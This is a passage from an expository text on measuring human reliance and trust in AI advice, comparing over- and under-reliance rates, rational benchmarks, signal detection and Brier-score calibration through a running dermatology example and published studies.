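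The same reversal appears in real data. Berger and colleagues analysed over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people in ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When the AI disagreed with people and was right, they adopted its answer in 34% of cases. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own in 80%. These averages give a sensitivity of about 0.43 and a bias of about 0.63, which indicates a marked reluctance to take advice. If we include the cases of agreement and assume that nobody abandoned an answer the AI shared, people ended up with the AI's answer in roughly 82% of the cases where it was right and 55% where it was wrong. The bias then becomes about −0.5, so the same people could be described as stubborn or gullible depending on whether cases of agreement are counted.

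Sensitivity calculated over disagreements is a better measure of how people judge advice, because sensitivity calculated over all cases also reflects how good they are at the task. Before the dermatologist saw any advice, her answers already matched 50 of the AI's 80 right answers and 10 of its 20 wrong ones, which would give her a sensitivity of 0.32 over all cases even if she ignored the advice. With the advice, her sensitivity happens to be 0.51 by both calculations, but in the averages from Berger and colleagues it is nearly twice as high over all cases as over disagreements.

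Berger and colleagues use the method to explain why a tiebreaking procedure led to more accurate decisions than showing people the AI's answer. In the procedure, which they simulated, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer either breaks the tie whenever the first person and the AI disagree. Accuracy was about 4.5 percentage points higher than with advice. The researchers attribute the lower accuracy with advice to both poor discrimination and too little reliance on the AI. The averages suggest that too little reliance matters more. Tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong, so their sensitivity was about 0.48, only slightly higher than the 0.43 of people who took advice. But they sided with the AI far more often, and it was usually right. However, the ten datasets are quite different, and Berger and colleagues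 found large differences in both sensitivity and bias between them, so the averages may not represent each dataset well.

Signal detection has practical limits too. The equations above assume that impressions of right and wrong advice vary equally. They also fail when someone accepts all the wrong advice or none of it, because $z$ is then infinite. This will happen often in a study with four planted errors, such as Spillner's, and researchers must then adjust the rates or pool participants. The method also doesn't show where a person's threshold should be, which depends on how accurate the AI is and what the person could have known. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a similar separation but compares people with a rational decision-maker.

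### What 22 studies measured

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 peer-reviewed studies published since 2018. Ten took the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. Schemmer and colleagues published their measures only in 2023, so other researchers adopted them quickly. The review excludes experiments that recorded only accuracy, agreement or switching, so it does not show how many researchers never ask whether reliance was appropriate.

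| Measure | Studies out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
| Accuracy when the first answer and the advice differ | 5 |

All eight studies that reported under-reliance also reported over-reliance, and five others reported only over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis think researchers should give the two equal weight, and the threshold table above shows why. A warning label that made the dermatologist more suspicious could cut her over-reliance from 70% to 40% but raise her under-reliance from 15% to 40%, and she would make 14 fewer correct diagnoses. Researchers who measured only over-reliance would think the label had worked. If they also measured accuracy, they would see that she made fewer correct diagnoses, but not that increased under-reliance was the reason.

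Under-reliance can be as harmful as over-reliance. A patient whose melanoma goes undetected is no better off if the doctor ignored good advice from an AI than if the AI misled the doctor. In the data from Berger and colleagues, the AI was right in most of its disagreements with people. The emphasis on over-reliance is understandable, though, because a doctor misled by an AI makes a more alarming story than one who ignored good advice and made the mistake she would have made anyway.

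According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), some researchers report the two sides of appropriate reliance separately, some add them, some take a ratio, and some, like Schemmer and colleagues, treat them as two dimensions. Adding them loses information. The dermatologist's two scores of 0.60 add up to 1.2, but so do a score of 1.0 for relative AI reliance and 0.2 for relative self-reliance, which describe someone who nearly always switches to the AI's answer when the two disagree.

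The five studies in the table's last row summarize reliance by accuracy over initial disagreements. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses this measure alongside the two relative measures, because cases without a disagreement do not clearly show reliance. The dermatologist ends up right on 24 of her 40 disagreements, or 60%. This figure depends on how often the AI is right when the two disagree, and she would have scored 75% by accepting its answer every time.

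The lack of a common measure makes it hard to combine the findings. Raees and Papangelis report that attempts to improve appropriate reliance had a positive effect in seven studies, a negative effect in five and no clear effect in six. They list designs that make people think before accepting advice as helpful, and example-based explanations as having no clear effect. But a design that raises relative AI reliance and lowers relative self-reliance could fall into any of these three groups, depending on what the researchers measured. According to the review's lists, only two of the 22 studies reported both an over-reliance rate and relative AI reliance, so there is little basis for converting results from one measure to the other.

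### Small denominators

The relative measures discard most of the data. Of the dermatologist's 100 decisions, only 30 count towards relative AI reliance and 10 towards relative self-reliance. With 6 successes in 10, the 95% confidence interval for her relative self-reliance runs from about 31% to 83%, so she could be easy to mislead or very hard to mislead.

Most participants judge far fewer than 100 cases. The AI in Schemmer's experiment was 86% accurate, so 16 reviews picked at random would have included only about two with wrong advice, and a typical participant would have initially judged about one of those correctly. The researchers therefore chose the reviews so that half of the advice was wrong. Even so, each of a participant's two scores rests on roughly four reviews, and a single change of mind can move a score by 25 percentage points. This selection also made the AI's advice no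 more accurate than a coin flip, unlike the advice of any tool people would choose to use.

The problem is worse for experts who are almost always right at first, because they leave few mistakes for the AI to correct. If an expert makes no mistakes, her relative AI reliance is undefined. Pooling all participants' decisions before dividing is more stable than averaging their individual scores, but it gives more weight to people who often disagree with the AI. A pooled score also cannot show which users need help.

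### The cases left out

Schemmer and colleagues have good reason to exclude cases in which the person and the AI agree, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) follows them because reliance cannot be inferred from such cases. But reliance may still occur in them. On ten moles, the dermatologist was wrong and the AI confirmed her mistake. She might have looked again at some of them without its advice. Researchers could test this by giving some participants a second look without advice, much as Love's team did in a fifth of its trials, and counting how many shared mistakes they correct.

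Tasks with more than two possible answers create another gap, because a person can switch from one wrong answer to another on the AI's advice. Suppose a birdwatcher says a wren is a sparrow, the AI says it is a finch, and she changes her answer to finch. She has followed wrong advice, but the appropriateness view does not cover this case because her first answer was also wrong. The eight-row table records it the same way as if she had kept her first answer. Ten of the 22 studies in the review used tasks with more than two options.

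The relative measures, like the switch rate, also require a first answer, given before the person sees the advice. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, avoid this requirement by dividing all decisions into four shares: right advice followed, wrong advice followed, right advice overridden and wrong advice overridden. For the dermatologist these are 68%, 14%, 12% and 6%. Researchers can calculate these shares in any workflow, but again cannot tell whether the advice influenced a decision or the person would have made the same one without it.

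When a study lacks participants' first answers, a control group's answers can partly replace them, as with the switch rate. Berger and colleagues did this case by case for four of their ten datasets. They set the acceptance rate to zero where everyone in the control group already agreed with the AI, since no shift was possible. This lowers the average, so the figures may overstate how much people in these four datasets resisted advice.

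### Why published rates don't compare

Even for the same 100 decisions, "over-reliance" can have several values, because researchers divide by different totals.

| Divided by | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong advice, or all right advice | 14/20 = 70% | 12/80 = 15% |
| Disagreements in which the person was right, or the AI was | 4/10 = 40% | 12/30 = 40% |
| All disagreements | 4/40 = 10% | 12/40 = 30% |
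| All decisions | 14/100 = 14% | 12/100 = 12% |

Depending on the row, the dermatologist's over-reliance is much higher than her under-reliance, much lower, or about the same. The figures for all disagreements use the formulas in the appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review, which conflict with the review's account of the traditional view. The appendix also prints the same expression as the numerator and denominator of relative self-reliance, which would give everyone a score of 100%. Definitions differ even within this review of the measures, so two experiments may not use the same one.

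Some researchers use the terms for a person's overall behaviour rather than for single decisions. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues suggest in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that people over-rely when they follow an AI more often than it is right, and under-rely when they follow it less often. The dermatologist agreed with the AI on 82% of the moles and it was right on 80%, so she over-relies slightly. We can learn very little about her choices from this definition. In the researchers' example, a person who follows a 70%-accurate AI exactly 70% of the time may be right in 40% to 100% of cases.

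Over-reliance rates differ between papers because the experiments differ, as well as the formulas. A rate depends on how hard the cases are, how often the person and the AI make the same mistakes, and which errors the researchers planted. A rate of 40% in one paper and 60% in another is therefore no evidence that the second system misleads people more. Researchers could remove the differences due to formulas by reporting the number of decisions in each of the eight combinations, which would let readers calculate any of these rates.

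## Judging reliance by outcomes or by what the user could know

Researchers disagree about whether to score reliance by how each decision turned out or by what the person could have known when making it. Suppose an AI calls a mole benign, and the evidence available to the dermatologist suggests a 90% chance that the AI is right. She accepts its answer, and the mole turns out to be malignant. Her decision counts as a failure in the over-reliance rate because the advice was wrong, even though accepting it was reasonable.

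### The argument for outcomes, and the objection

The argument for scoring reliance by outcomes starts from the reason for involving a person, which is that she can override the AI's mistakes. If a question has only two possible answers, she decides correctly when she follows right advice or overrides wrong advice, and incorrectly otherwise. If the purpose of relying on an AI is to decide correctly, the correct answer shows whether she should have relied on it in each case. Anyone who consistently gets this right must be able to tell right advice from wrong. Raees and Papangelis argue that always following an accurate system is therefore not appropriate reliance, even if it leads to good results, because the user is merely complying. Outcome scoring is also practical, since researchers need only the correct answers, not an estimate of what the user could have known.

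A wrong decision does not by itself show that the user should not have relied on the advice. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the treatment happened to go badly. They also imagine two loan applications with identical details, for which an AI gives the same advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so judging reliance by outcomes would require the loan officer to accept the advice in one case and reject it in the other, although the officer had no way to tell the applications apart. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, similarly argue that taking an umbrella after a forecast of rain is not a bad decision just because the day stays dry.

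Luck does not even out over many decisions in an over-reliance rate, which covers only the cases where the recommendation was wrong. Suppose a person receives 100 recommendations, each with a 90% chance of being right, and cannot tell them apart. If she accepts them all, she will be right about 90 times, but her over-reliance rate will be 100% because she accepted all ten or so of the wrong ones. If she rejects half of them at random, her over-reliance rate and her accuracy will both fall to about 50%. Collecting more decisions would change neither result. Luck does largely cancel out when researchers compare two groups who see the same cases and advice, so outcome scores are safer for comparing designs than for judging whether people rely too much.

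Fok and Weld propose that reliance is appropriate when a person accepts an AI's advice if she can expect the AI to do better than she would, and rejects it otherwise. If people are right 60% of the time at some task and the AI 99.999% of the time, a person who is unsure should do what the AI says ("merely complying"), even if that answer turns out to be one of its rare mistakes.

However, a standard based on what the user could know has to specify which information we expect her to use, because the verdict depends on it. A photographer who knows only that a camera's automatic exposure is usually accurate should leave it on, but one who also knows that it fails in snow should override it on a ski slope. Similarly, a user who knows that an AI rarely raises false alarms can accept its positive findings and check only the negative ones.

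### A rational benchmark

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, by Ziyang Guo, Yifan Wu, Jason Hartline and Jessica Hullman, turns this idea into a calculation. It begins with a contradiction in the usual definitions. In many experiments, people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should have followed it more. Yet researchers who use the outcome-based definition often find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which they call over-reliance. For example, of the dermatologist's 26 errors on 100 moles, 14 came from accepting wrong advice and 12 from rejecting right advice, but she would have made only 20 errors if she had accepted all the advice.

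Researchers who use the framework first define the decision problem. They specify what is uncertain (whether the mole is malignant), what information the person has (the image, her first answer, the AI's answer and any explanation), and how often each combination of information occurs with a malignant or a benign mole. They treat her final decision as a choice between her first answer and the AI's. They then set a payoff, for example one point for a correct diagnosis and none for a wrong one.

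Next, they imagine a rational decision-maker who has the same information, knows these frequencies, and always chooses the answer with the higher expected payoff. Her average payoff is the rational benchmark, $R$. The share of disagreements in which she chooses the AI's answer is the appropriate level of reliance. A real person over-relies if her switch rate is above this level and under-relies if it is below. These labels describe a pattern of behaviour, so a single unlucky decision does not count as over-reliance.

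The person's actual average payoff, $B$, usually falls short of the benchmark. To find out why, the researchers calculate $R_m$, the best payoff she could have achieved by choosing the AI's answer exactly as often as she did, but in the most promising cases. This divides her loss into two parts:

$$R - B = \underbrace{(R - R_m)}_{\text{reliance loss}} + \underbrace{(R_m - B)}_{\text{discrimination loss}}$$

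Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. Measuring both in payoffs keeps harmless deviations from looking serious. For example, if the AI and the person are about equally likely to be right in every case, the person can switch to the AI's answer far too often and lose almost none of the payoff.

### The 100 decisions against the benchmark

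The table compares the dermatologist with other ways of using the same advice, and gives the traditional rates of over-reliance and under-reliance.

| Strategy | Correct out of 100 | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every first answer | 60 | 50% | 38% |
| Switch at random on 22 of the 40 disagreements | 71 | 78% | 17% |
| The dermatologist's own choices | 74 | 70% | 15% |
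| Accept all advice | 80 | 100% | 0% |
| Choose perfectly between first answer and advice | 90 | 50% | 0% |

The dermatologist does three points better than she would by switching at random at the same rate. Accepting all of the AI's advice would have been better, even though it gives the worst possible over-reliance rate. Someone who chose the correct answer whenever either she or the AI had it would still have an over-reliance rate of 50%, because the two make the same ten mistakes.

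With perfect choice as the benchmark, the appropriate level of reliance is 75%, since the AI is right in 30 of the 40 disagreements. The dermatologist switched in only 55% of them, so she under-relies. If she had switched the same number of times, 22, but always to the right answer, she would have diagnosed 82 moles correctly. Her shortfall of 16 points is therefore 8 points of reliance loss and 8 of discrimination loss.

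She could choose perfectly only with hindsight, though. Suppose her only guide to when to switch was how sure she felt. In 10 of the disagreements she felt sure, and she was right in 6 of them. In the other 30 she felt unsure, and the AI was right in 26. Her best policy would have been to switch whenever she felt unsure, which gives 82 correct diagnoses. If she had switched 22 times and only when unsure, she could have expected about 76. Her shortfall against this more realistic benchmark is 8 points, of which about 6 are reliance loss and 2 are discrimination loss. A designer using the hindsight benchmark would work equally hard on helping her spot the AI's mistakes and on persuading her to follow it more, but the realistic benchmark makes the second clearly the priority.

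Guo's team faced this problem in real data, where almost every case is unique. They calculated an upper estimate of the benchmark as if the rational decision-maker could have known the answers in the data. For a lower estimate, they grouped similar cases and checked the results on held-out data. Their main results use the upper estimate, which can make people look worse at discrimination than they are, but their conclusions also held with the lower one.

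They reanalysed three experiments. In one, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had asked people to answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not help, and Bansal's team suspected that explanations had made people over-rely. The reanalysis found that people did follow the AI more often than they should have, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of their lost performance came from following it on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust the AI less would have helped little.

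The second experiment was Lai and Tan's study of hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained little from their first answers, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people can improve on an AI. In the third experiment, participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who gave a first answer before seeing the AI's advice had less reliance loss but slightly more discrimination loss. The original analysis had found no clear difference between the two workflows.

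### When a person can improve on the AI

Opposite changes in reliance can raise accuracy by the same amount. Schoeffer and colleagues describe a person who accepts half the advice of a 70%-accurate AI. She can't tell when the advice is right, so she makes the correct decision half the time. One explanation leads her to accept only 30% of the advice, all of it right. Another leads her to accept 90%, and she is wrong every time she overrides the AI. Both explanations raise her accuracy to 60%.

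Schoeffer and colleagues also work out when a person's involvement makes decisions better than the AI's alone, which they call complementarity. With two possible answers, each justified override adds a correct decision and each unjustified one removes a correct decision:

$$\text{final accuracy} = \text{AI accuracy} + \text{right overrides} - \text{wrong overrides}$$

For the dermatologist, this gives 80 + 6 − 12 = 74. She is right in only a third of her overrides and would have to be right in more than half to beat the AI.

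She also cannot beat the AI if she overrides it too often. The AI misjudges 20 moles, so at most 20 overrides can be right, and 40 or more overrides leave her no better than the AI. In general, a person can beat an AI with accuracy $a$ only by accepting more than $2a - 1$ of its advice, which is more than 60% for an AI that is right 80% of the time and more than 98% for one that is right 99% of the time. Accepting too much advice does not rule out improving on the AI in this way.

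These conditions do not carry over to tasks with many possible answers, because a person who rejects wrong advice may still get the answer wrong. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Both can always tell when it is right, so their reliance is equally good. But Avery is right 80% of the time on her own and Blake 50%, so with the AI their accuracies are 82% and 55%.

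A person can also beat the AI by luck. If six of its ten recommendations are right and she overrides one at random, she has a 40% chance of doing better than it did. A few participants who outperform the AI in a short experiment are therefore weak evidence of complementarity.

Schoeffer and colleagues propose a score from 0 to 1 to separate skill from the amount of reliance. It shows where a person's accuracy falls between the worst and best possible for someone who accepts that much advice. The dermatologist accepts 82%, so she could have been right about anywhere from 62 to 98 moles. She was right about 74, so her score is 0.33. The score depends partly on the AI's accuracy, although Schoeffer and colleagues regard it as independent and recommend it for comparing studies for that reason. A person who cannot judge advice at all, and who accepts it more often than it is right, will on average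 score 1 minus the AI's accuracy. That is 0.2 with the dermatologist's AI but 0.4 with one that is right 60% of the time. In two of the studies they compare, people scored 0.29 and 0.53, where chance would give about 0.33 and 0.43, so nearly half of the gap between the studies comes from the AIs' accuracy.

### Missed cases and false alarms

So far, every error has counted the same. An unnecessary biopsy is unpleasant, however, while a missed melanoma can be fatal. If missing a case costs $\beta$ times as much as a false alarm, a doctor minimises the expected cost by treating a mole as malignant whenever the probability of malignancy is at least

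$$\frac{1}{1+\beta}$$

*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the same formula to kidneys from deceased donors. Its main results assume that wrongly keeping a kidney in the standard allocation order is twice as bad as wrongly removing it. The system should then keep a kidney in the order only if the probability that it belongs there is at least two thirds.

The formula changes the assessment of the mole example at the start of this section. If the AI's answer of "benign" had a 90% chance of being right, the mole had a 10% chance of being malignant. If a missed melanoma is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, the threshold for a biopsy is just under 5%, so the dermatologist should have rejected the advice even though it was very probably right. Outcome scoring would count that rejection as under-reliance whenever the mole turned out to be benign, which would be 90%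 of the time.

The comparison between her and the AI can also reverse if some errors are worse than others. Suppose that in all 18 of her overrides, the AI called a mole benign and she ordered a biopsy anyway. She then caught 6 melanomas that the AI would have missed, but ordered 12 unnecessary biopsies. Her accuracy is 6 points lower than the AI's, but her decisions are better overall if a missed melanoma is more than twice as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) simulates clinicians who ignore every negative reading from an image-reading AI. When the AI and the clinicians complemented each other most, this produced an expected benefit of 0.066, compared with 0.041 for the AI alone.

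When some errors do more harm than others, Schoeffer and colleagues suggest using a score that penalises accepting wrong advice more than rejecting correct advice. This does not solve the dermatologist's problem. A doctor can miss a melanoma either by accepting a wrong "benign" or by rejecting a correct "malignant", so the weights need to reflect what happens to the patient.

There is often no agreement on how much worse one kind of error is than another. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) studied bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, and randomly varied whether the judge saw an algorithm's recommendation. Seeing it did not significantly change how often judges made errors. Following the algorithm alone would have produced more errors, in particular more unnecessary cash bail. How to weigh unnecessary cash bail against a crime by someone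 released is a political question, so the researchers developed a test that shows for which weightings the data can rule out one system being better than another.

### What the benchmark needs

A rational benchmark is fair only if participants had the information it assumes. Hullman and colleagues examined 39 studies that drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions with AI. Only 10 gave participants enough information to work out the best choice in at least one condition, and only 7 clearly judged decisions by the same rule they used to pay participants. In a typical study that gives too little information, participants learn that a model is 80% accurate overall but not how likely it is to be right when it gives a particular answer. Researchers can still show in such a study that one design leads to more accurate decisions than another, but they cannot show that participants reasoned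 badly.

Researchers can sometimes estimate the probabilities from data. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI that was more accurate than 78% of them. The AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, because they helped when the AI was confident but did harm when it was uncertain. More information would not make a rational person with correct beliefs do worse on average, so the harm in uncertain cases is evidence of a mistake, and this evidence does not depend on hindsight about any one patient. In the model that best fitted the data, radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image.

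Even here, the "correct" diagnosis was the combined opinion of five experienced specialists, because most of the conditions have no definitive test. In bail decisions, the correct answer may be unobservable, because if a judge demands cash bail, nobody can know what the defendant would have done if released without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues could estimate how the recommendations changed the judges' error rate, but not the error rate itself. Without knowing which recommendations were wrong, researchers cannot calculate an over-reliance rate either.

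The person may also know something that the researchers did not record. A dermatologist in a clinic can feel the mole and ask how fast it has grown, so a benchmark based only on the image might count a well-informed override of the AI as a mistake. Guo's team include the person's first answer in their benchmark, which captures part of this knowledge, but the answer "malignant" alone does not show how strong the dermatologist's reasons were.

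Researchers may also be uncertain about the payoff, that is, how much each error matters. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, therefore check their estimates across a family of scoring rules. But users may also care about things other than errors. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) shows that a person can rationally accept an AI's answer even when she would be more accurate on her own, if the improvement is not worth the effort. In the model in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), a worker whose evaluators penalise reliance on AI keeps some answers that she knows the AI would probably have improved. Both people would fall short of a benchmark that counts only correct answers, but teaching them when the AI is right would not help, because they already know.

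## Calibrated trust and the problem of a common scale

Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's trustworthiness. Suppose the users of a diagnostic tool give it an average trust score of 3.8 on a five-point scale, and the tool is right 80% of the time. To compare these figures, researchers need to put them on the same scale. Dividing 3.8 by 5 gives 76%, so the users seem to trust the tool slightly too little. But the lowest possible answer is 1, and if 1 stands for 0% and 5 for 100%, 3.8 becomes (3.8 − 1)/4, or 70%.

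*CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a testbed for trust calibration, applies the second method to seven-point answers. It subtracts 1 from each answer, divides by 6 and averages the results to estimate a user's initial trust. Some questions are about privacy concerns and risk aversion, but the calculation does not reverse the answers to them, so a more worried user starts with a higher trust score.

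Even with better questions, both conversions assume that complete agreement with "I trust this system" means expecting 100% accuracy, but people need not use the scale this way. Someone might strongly agree that she trusts a weather forecast that is right 80% of the time, because a wrong forecast would at worst get her wet, but strongly disagree that she trusts brakes that work 99% of the time. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveyed 96 publications on attempts to calibrate trust and concluded that trust and capability lie on different scales, so they cannot be compared directly.

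### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See drew calibration as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability. Points above the line represent overtrust, where trust exceeds what the system can do, and points below it represent distrust, where trust falls short. The graph has no units, so it illustrates the idea but doesn't show how to determine where a person falls on it.

Lee and See also distinguish calibration from resolution, which is how precisely a person's trust separates more capable systems from less capable ones. Suppose someone uses three tools that are right 50%, 70% and 90% of the time. If she expects 60%, 80% and 100%, her resolution is good but she overtrusts every tool by ten percentage points. If she expects 68%, 70% and 72%, her average expectation is correct but her resolution is poor, because she overtrusts the worst tool by 18 points and distrusts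 the best by the same amount.

Specificity is the degree to which trust applies to a particular part of a system or a particular moment. With high functional specificity, a driver might trust her car to keep its distance on a motorway but not to park. With high temporal specificity, her trust would also fall when fog blocks the car's sensors and recover when the fog clears. If a student expected Carter and colleagues' ship-identification adviser to be right half the time in any weather, the student's trust would have had no temporal specificity.

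People who trust machines readily can still have good resolution. Lee and See cite an experiment by Indramani Singh, Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman in which people who scored high on complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. This may be because trusting people are better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do, but Lee and See think this explanation needs more research.

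### How researchers test calibration

The most common test in Wischnewski's survey compares trust in systems of different reliability. For example, Jing Chen and colleagues gave participants systems that were 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. Researchers who use this test count trust as calibrated if people report more trust in the more reliable systems. They do not need to convert trust into a percentage, but they have to assume that a difference in the right direction is enough to show calibration. People could overtrust all four systems and still report more trust in the more reliable ones.

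Wischnewski and colleagues advise researchers against testing calibration by comparing people's trust in machines of different quality. The advice seems too strong, because this comparison can show whether people respond to quality, which a match between trust and accuracy on one machine cannot. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes a view on which trust is calibrated only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Someone who expects 80% accuracy from every machine will match an 80%-accurate one by accident, and researchers can find this out only by changing the machine. The comparison does not, however, show whether people respond enough.

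Other researchers calculate the correlation between trust and reliability, the method Wischnewski and colleagues prefer. This method uses more of the data but does not solve the problem. A person who expects 90%, 92% and 94% accuracy from tools that are right 50%, 70% and 90% of the time has a perfect correlation, although she badly overtrusts the first two. The size of the change in her trust would be more informative, but on a questionnaire scale nobody knows how large the change should be. Stephanie Merritt and colleagues, who measured how much each person's trust changed with reliability, acknowledged that people whose trust changes dramatically may be overreacting.

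A third test compares users' estimates of a system's accuracy with its actual accuracy. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey, cites definitions of appropriate trust as agreement between a system's perceived and actual performance. Both figures are percentages, so they share a scale, but the test assumes that expected accuracy is a valid proxy for trust. That seems reasonable for Ventura's participants, whose ratings of trust and expected accuracy were nearly interchangeable, but less so when people have something to lose.

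Researchers can also use reliance as a stand-in for trust, as 18 of the surveyed papers did. In an experiment by Theodore Jensen and colleagues, participants looked for dangerous vehicles in a set of images and could check each image themselves or leave it to an automated aid. Participants earned credit for speed and accuracy, so the researchers could calculate how many images they should delegate. Delegating more than that could count as over-trust, and delegating fewer as under-trust. But as Wischnewski and colleagues point out, people may delegate only because they want less work, rather than because they trust the aid.

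The best rate of reliance on an AI system doesn't necessarily equal the system's reliability. According to *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023), Ning Wang and David Pynadath counted trust in a robot as appropriate when both self-reported trust and the share of recommendations people followed matched the robot's reliability. But in choices between two options, someone who followed a random 80% of the recommendations from an 80%-accurate robot would be right 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 80% if she followed them all.

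*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* notes that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, although the two are different concepts. This makes it impossible to learn whether one leads to the other. If a user's choices are the only evidence that her trust is calibrated, her calibrated trust cannot also explain those choices.

Researchers can ask users whether they trust a system the right amount. In *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, Rehman (2026) surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea, each of whom chose a system they had used. Three questions covered whether their trust matched the system's performance and whether they could judge when to trust it. The answers correlated at 0.63 with how much they trusted the system and at 0.60 with how much they said they relied on it.

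This method assumes that users would notice if their trust were wrong, but people who overtrust a system presumably think their trust is justified. Rehman acknowledges that those who trust a system may feel confident in that trust even when it is excessive. The correlation of 0.63 is some reason to suspect this problem, because a person who rightly distrusts a bad system is as well calibrated as one who rightly trusts a good system, so accurate judgements of calibration need not rise with trust. But the correlation could also arise if the judgements were accurate. People mostly keep using systems that work for them, so the survey may have included few people who rightly distrusted the system they chose. Rehman did not record which systems people had in mind, so nobody can check their answers against the systems' performance.

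In *Trust in automated vehicles*, Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) say that researchers in their field usually assess calibration rather than measure it objectively. They think such assessments reveal more about how, why and when people use automation. In one of their examples, a well-calibrated driver gets ready to take the wheel when she expects the car to ask her. Observers would probably agree that she is well calibrated and that a driver who falls asleep in a car that needs supervision is not. But this kind of judgement does not help researchers decide whether a trust score of 3.8 is well calibrated.

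### Scoring a probability for each case

The most direct test is to ask the user, for every piece of advice, how likely it is to be right. Researchers can then score her estimates against the correct answers with the Brier score:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is her estimate for case $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the advice was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which uses the score to test language models' confidence in their own answers, explains that it rewards honesty. If a user believes that the advice has a probability $q$ of being right but reports $p$, the score she should expect is

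$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

This is lowest when $p = q$, so she cannot gain by exaggerating or by hedging.

Suppose three users each see the same 100 pieces of advice, of which 80 are right. The advice is right in 90% of the 80 easier cases and 40% of the 20 harder ones. Working alone, each user would be right in 60% of the harder cases. They accept the advice unless they think they would do better themselves.

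| User | Estimate on the 80 easier cases | Estimate on the 20 harder cases | Brier score | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 0.16 | 80 |
| B | 90% | 40% | 0.12 | 84 |
| C | 100% | 50% | 0.13 | 84 |

User A and User B both expect the system to be right 80% of the time on average, and both are calibrated, because advice they rate at a given percentage is right that often. But only B can tell which cases the system is more likely to get wrong. She accepts its advice on the easier cases, which gives her 72 correct decisions, and decides the harder ones herself, getting 12 right. A has no reason to treat any case differently, so he accepts all the advice.

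User C overtrusts the system by ten points in every case, yet he makes exactly the same decisions as B and does better than the perfectly calibrated A. Statisticians can separate these two aspects of a set of estimates:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{calibration error} - \text{resolution} + a(1-a)$$

The last term depends only on the system's accuracy, $a$, and is 0.16 for all three users. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each of the user's estimates and how often the advice was right when she gave that estimate. It is 0 for A and B and 0.01 for C. Resolution, which is close to Lee and See's concept of the same name, is the average squared distance between those success rates and the system's overall accuracy. It is 0.04 for B and C but 0 for A. In this example, resolution adds four correct decisions, while perfect calibration doesn't add any.

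*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared two ways of adjusting an AI's confidence in its own answers. The first left an average gap of 0.048 between confidence and accuracy. The second left a gap of 0.077 but had a slightly better Brier score, 0.174 against 0.179. The researchers chose the second, despite its larger gap, because they needed to identify the doubtful cases.

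Brier scores are not comparable between systems of different accuracy. Someone who always says 95% about a system that is right 95% of the time scores 0.0475, far better than B, although she does not distinguish the system's correct answers from its errors. Researchers should therefore compare each user's score with the score from always stating the system's overall accuracy. B's score is a quarter lower than this baseline, which is 0.16 for B's system, while the user of the more accurate system only matches her baseline of 0.0475.

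People can get better at such estimates with practice. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants saw only how confident an AI was in an answer and predicted whether the answer was correct. They improved steadily when the AI was overconfident or underconfident, and even when it was less accurate the more confident it was. A score from a user's first hour may therefore underestimate how well she will learn to judge the system's answers, at least if she finds out which ones were right.

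Knowing when to doubt a system's advice helps only if the user has a better alternative. If B were right on just 30% of the harder cases when working alone, she would make 78 correct decisions by deciding those cases herself, two fewer than A. To judge how much a person should rely on a system, researchers need to know how well that person performs without it.

### Detecting over-trust from choices

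Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, used the person's own ability as the common scale. They considered questionnaires too intrusive for real work, so they tried to infer over-trust from choices. Their definition has two conditions:

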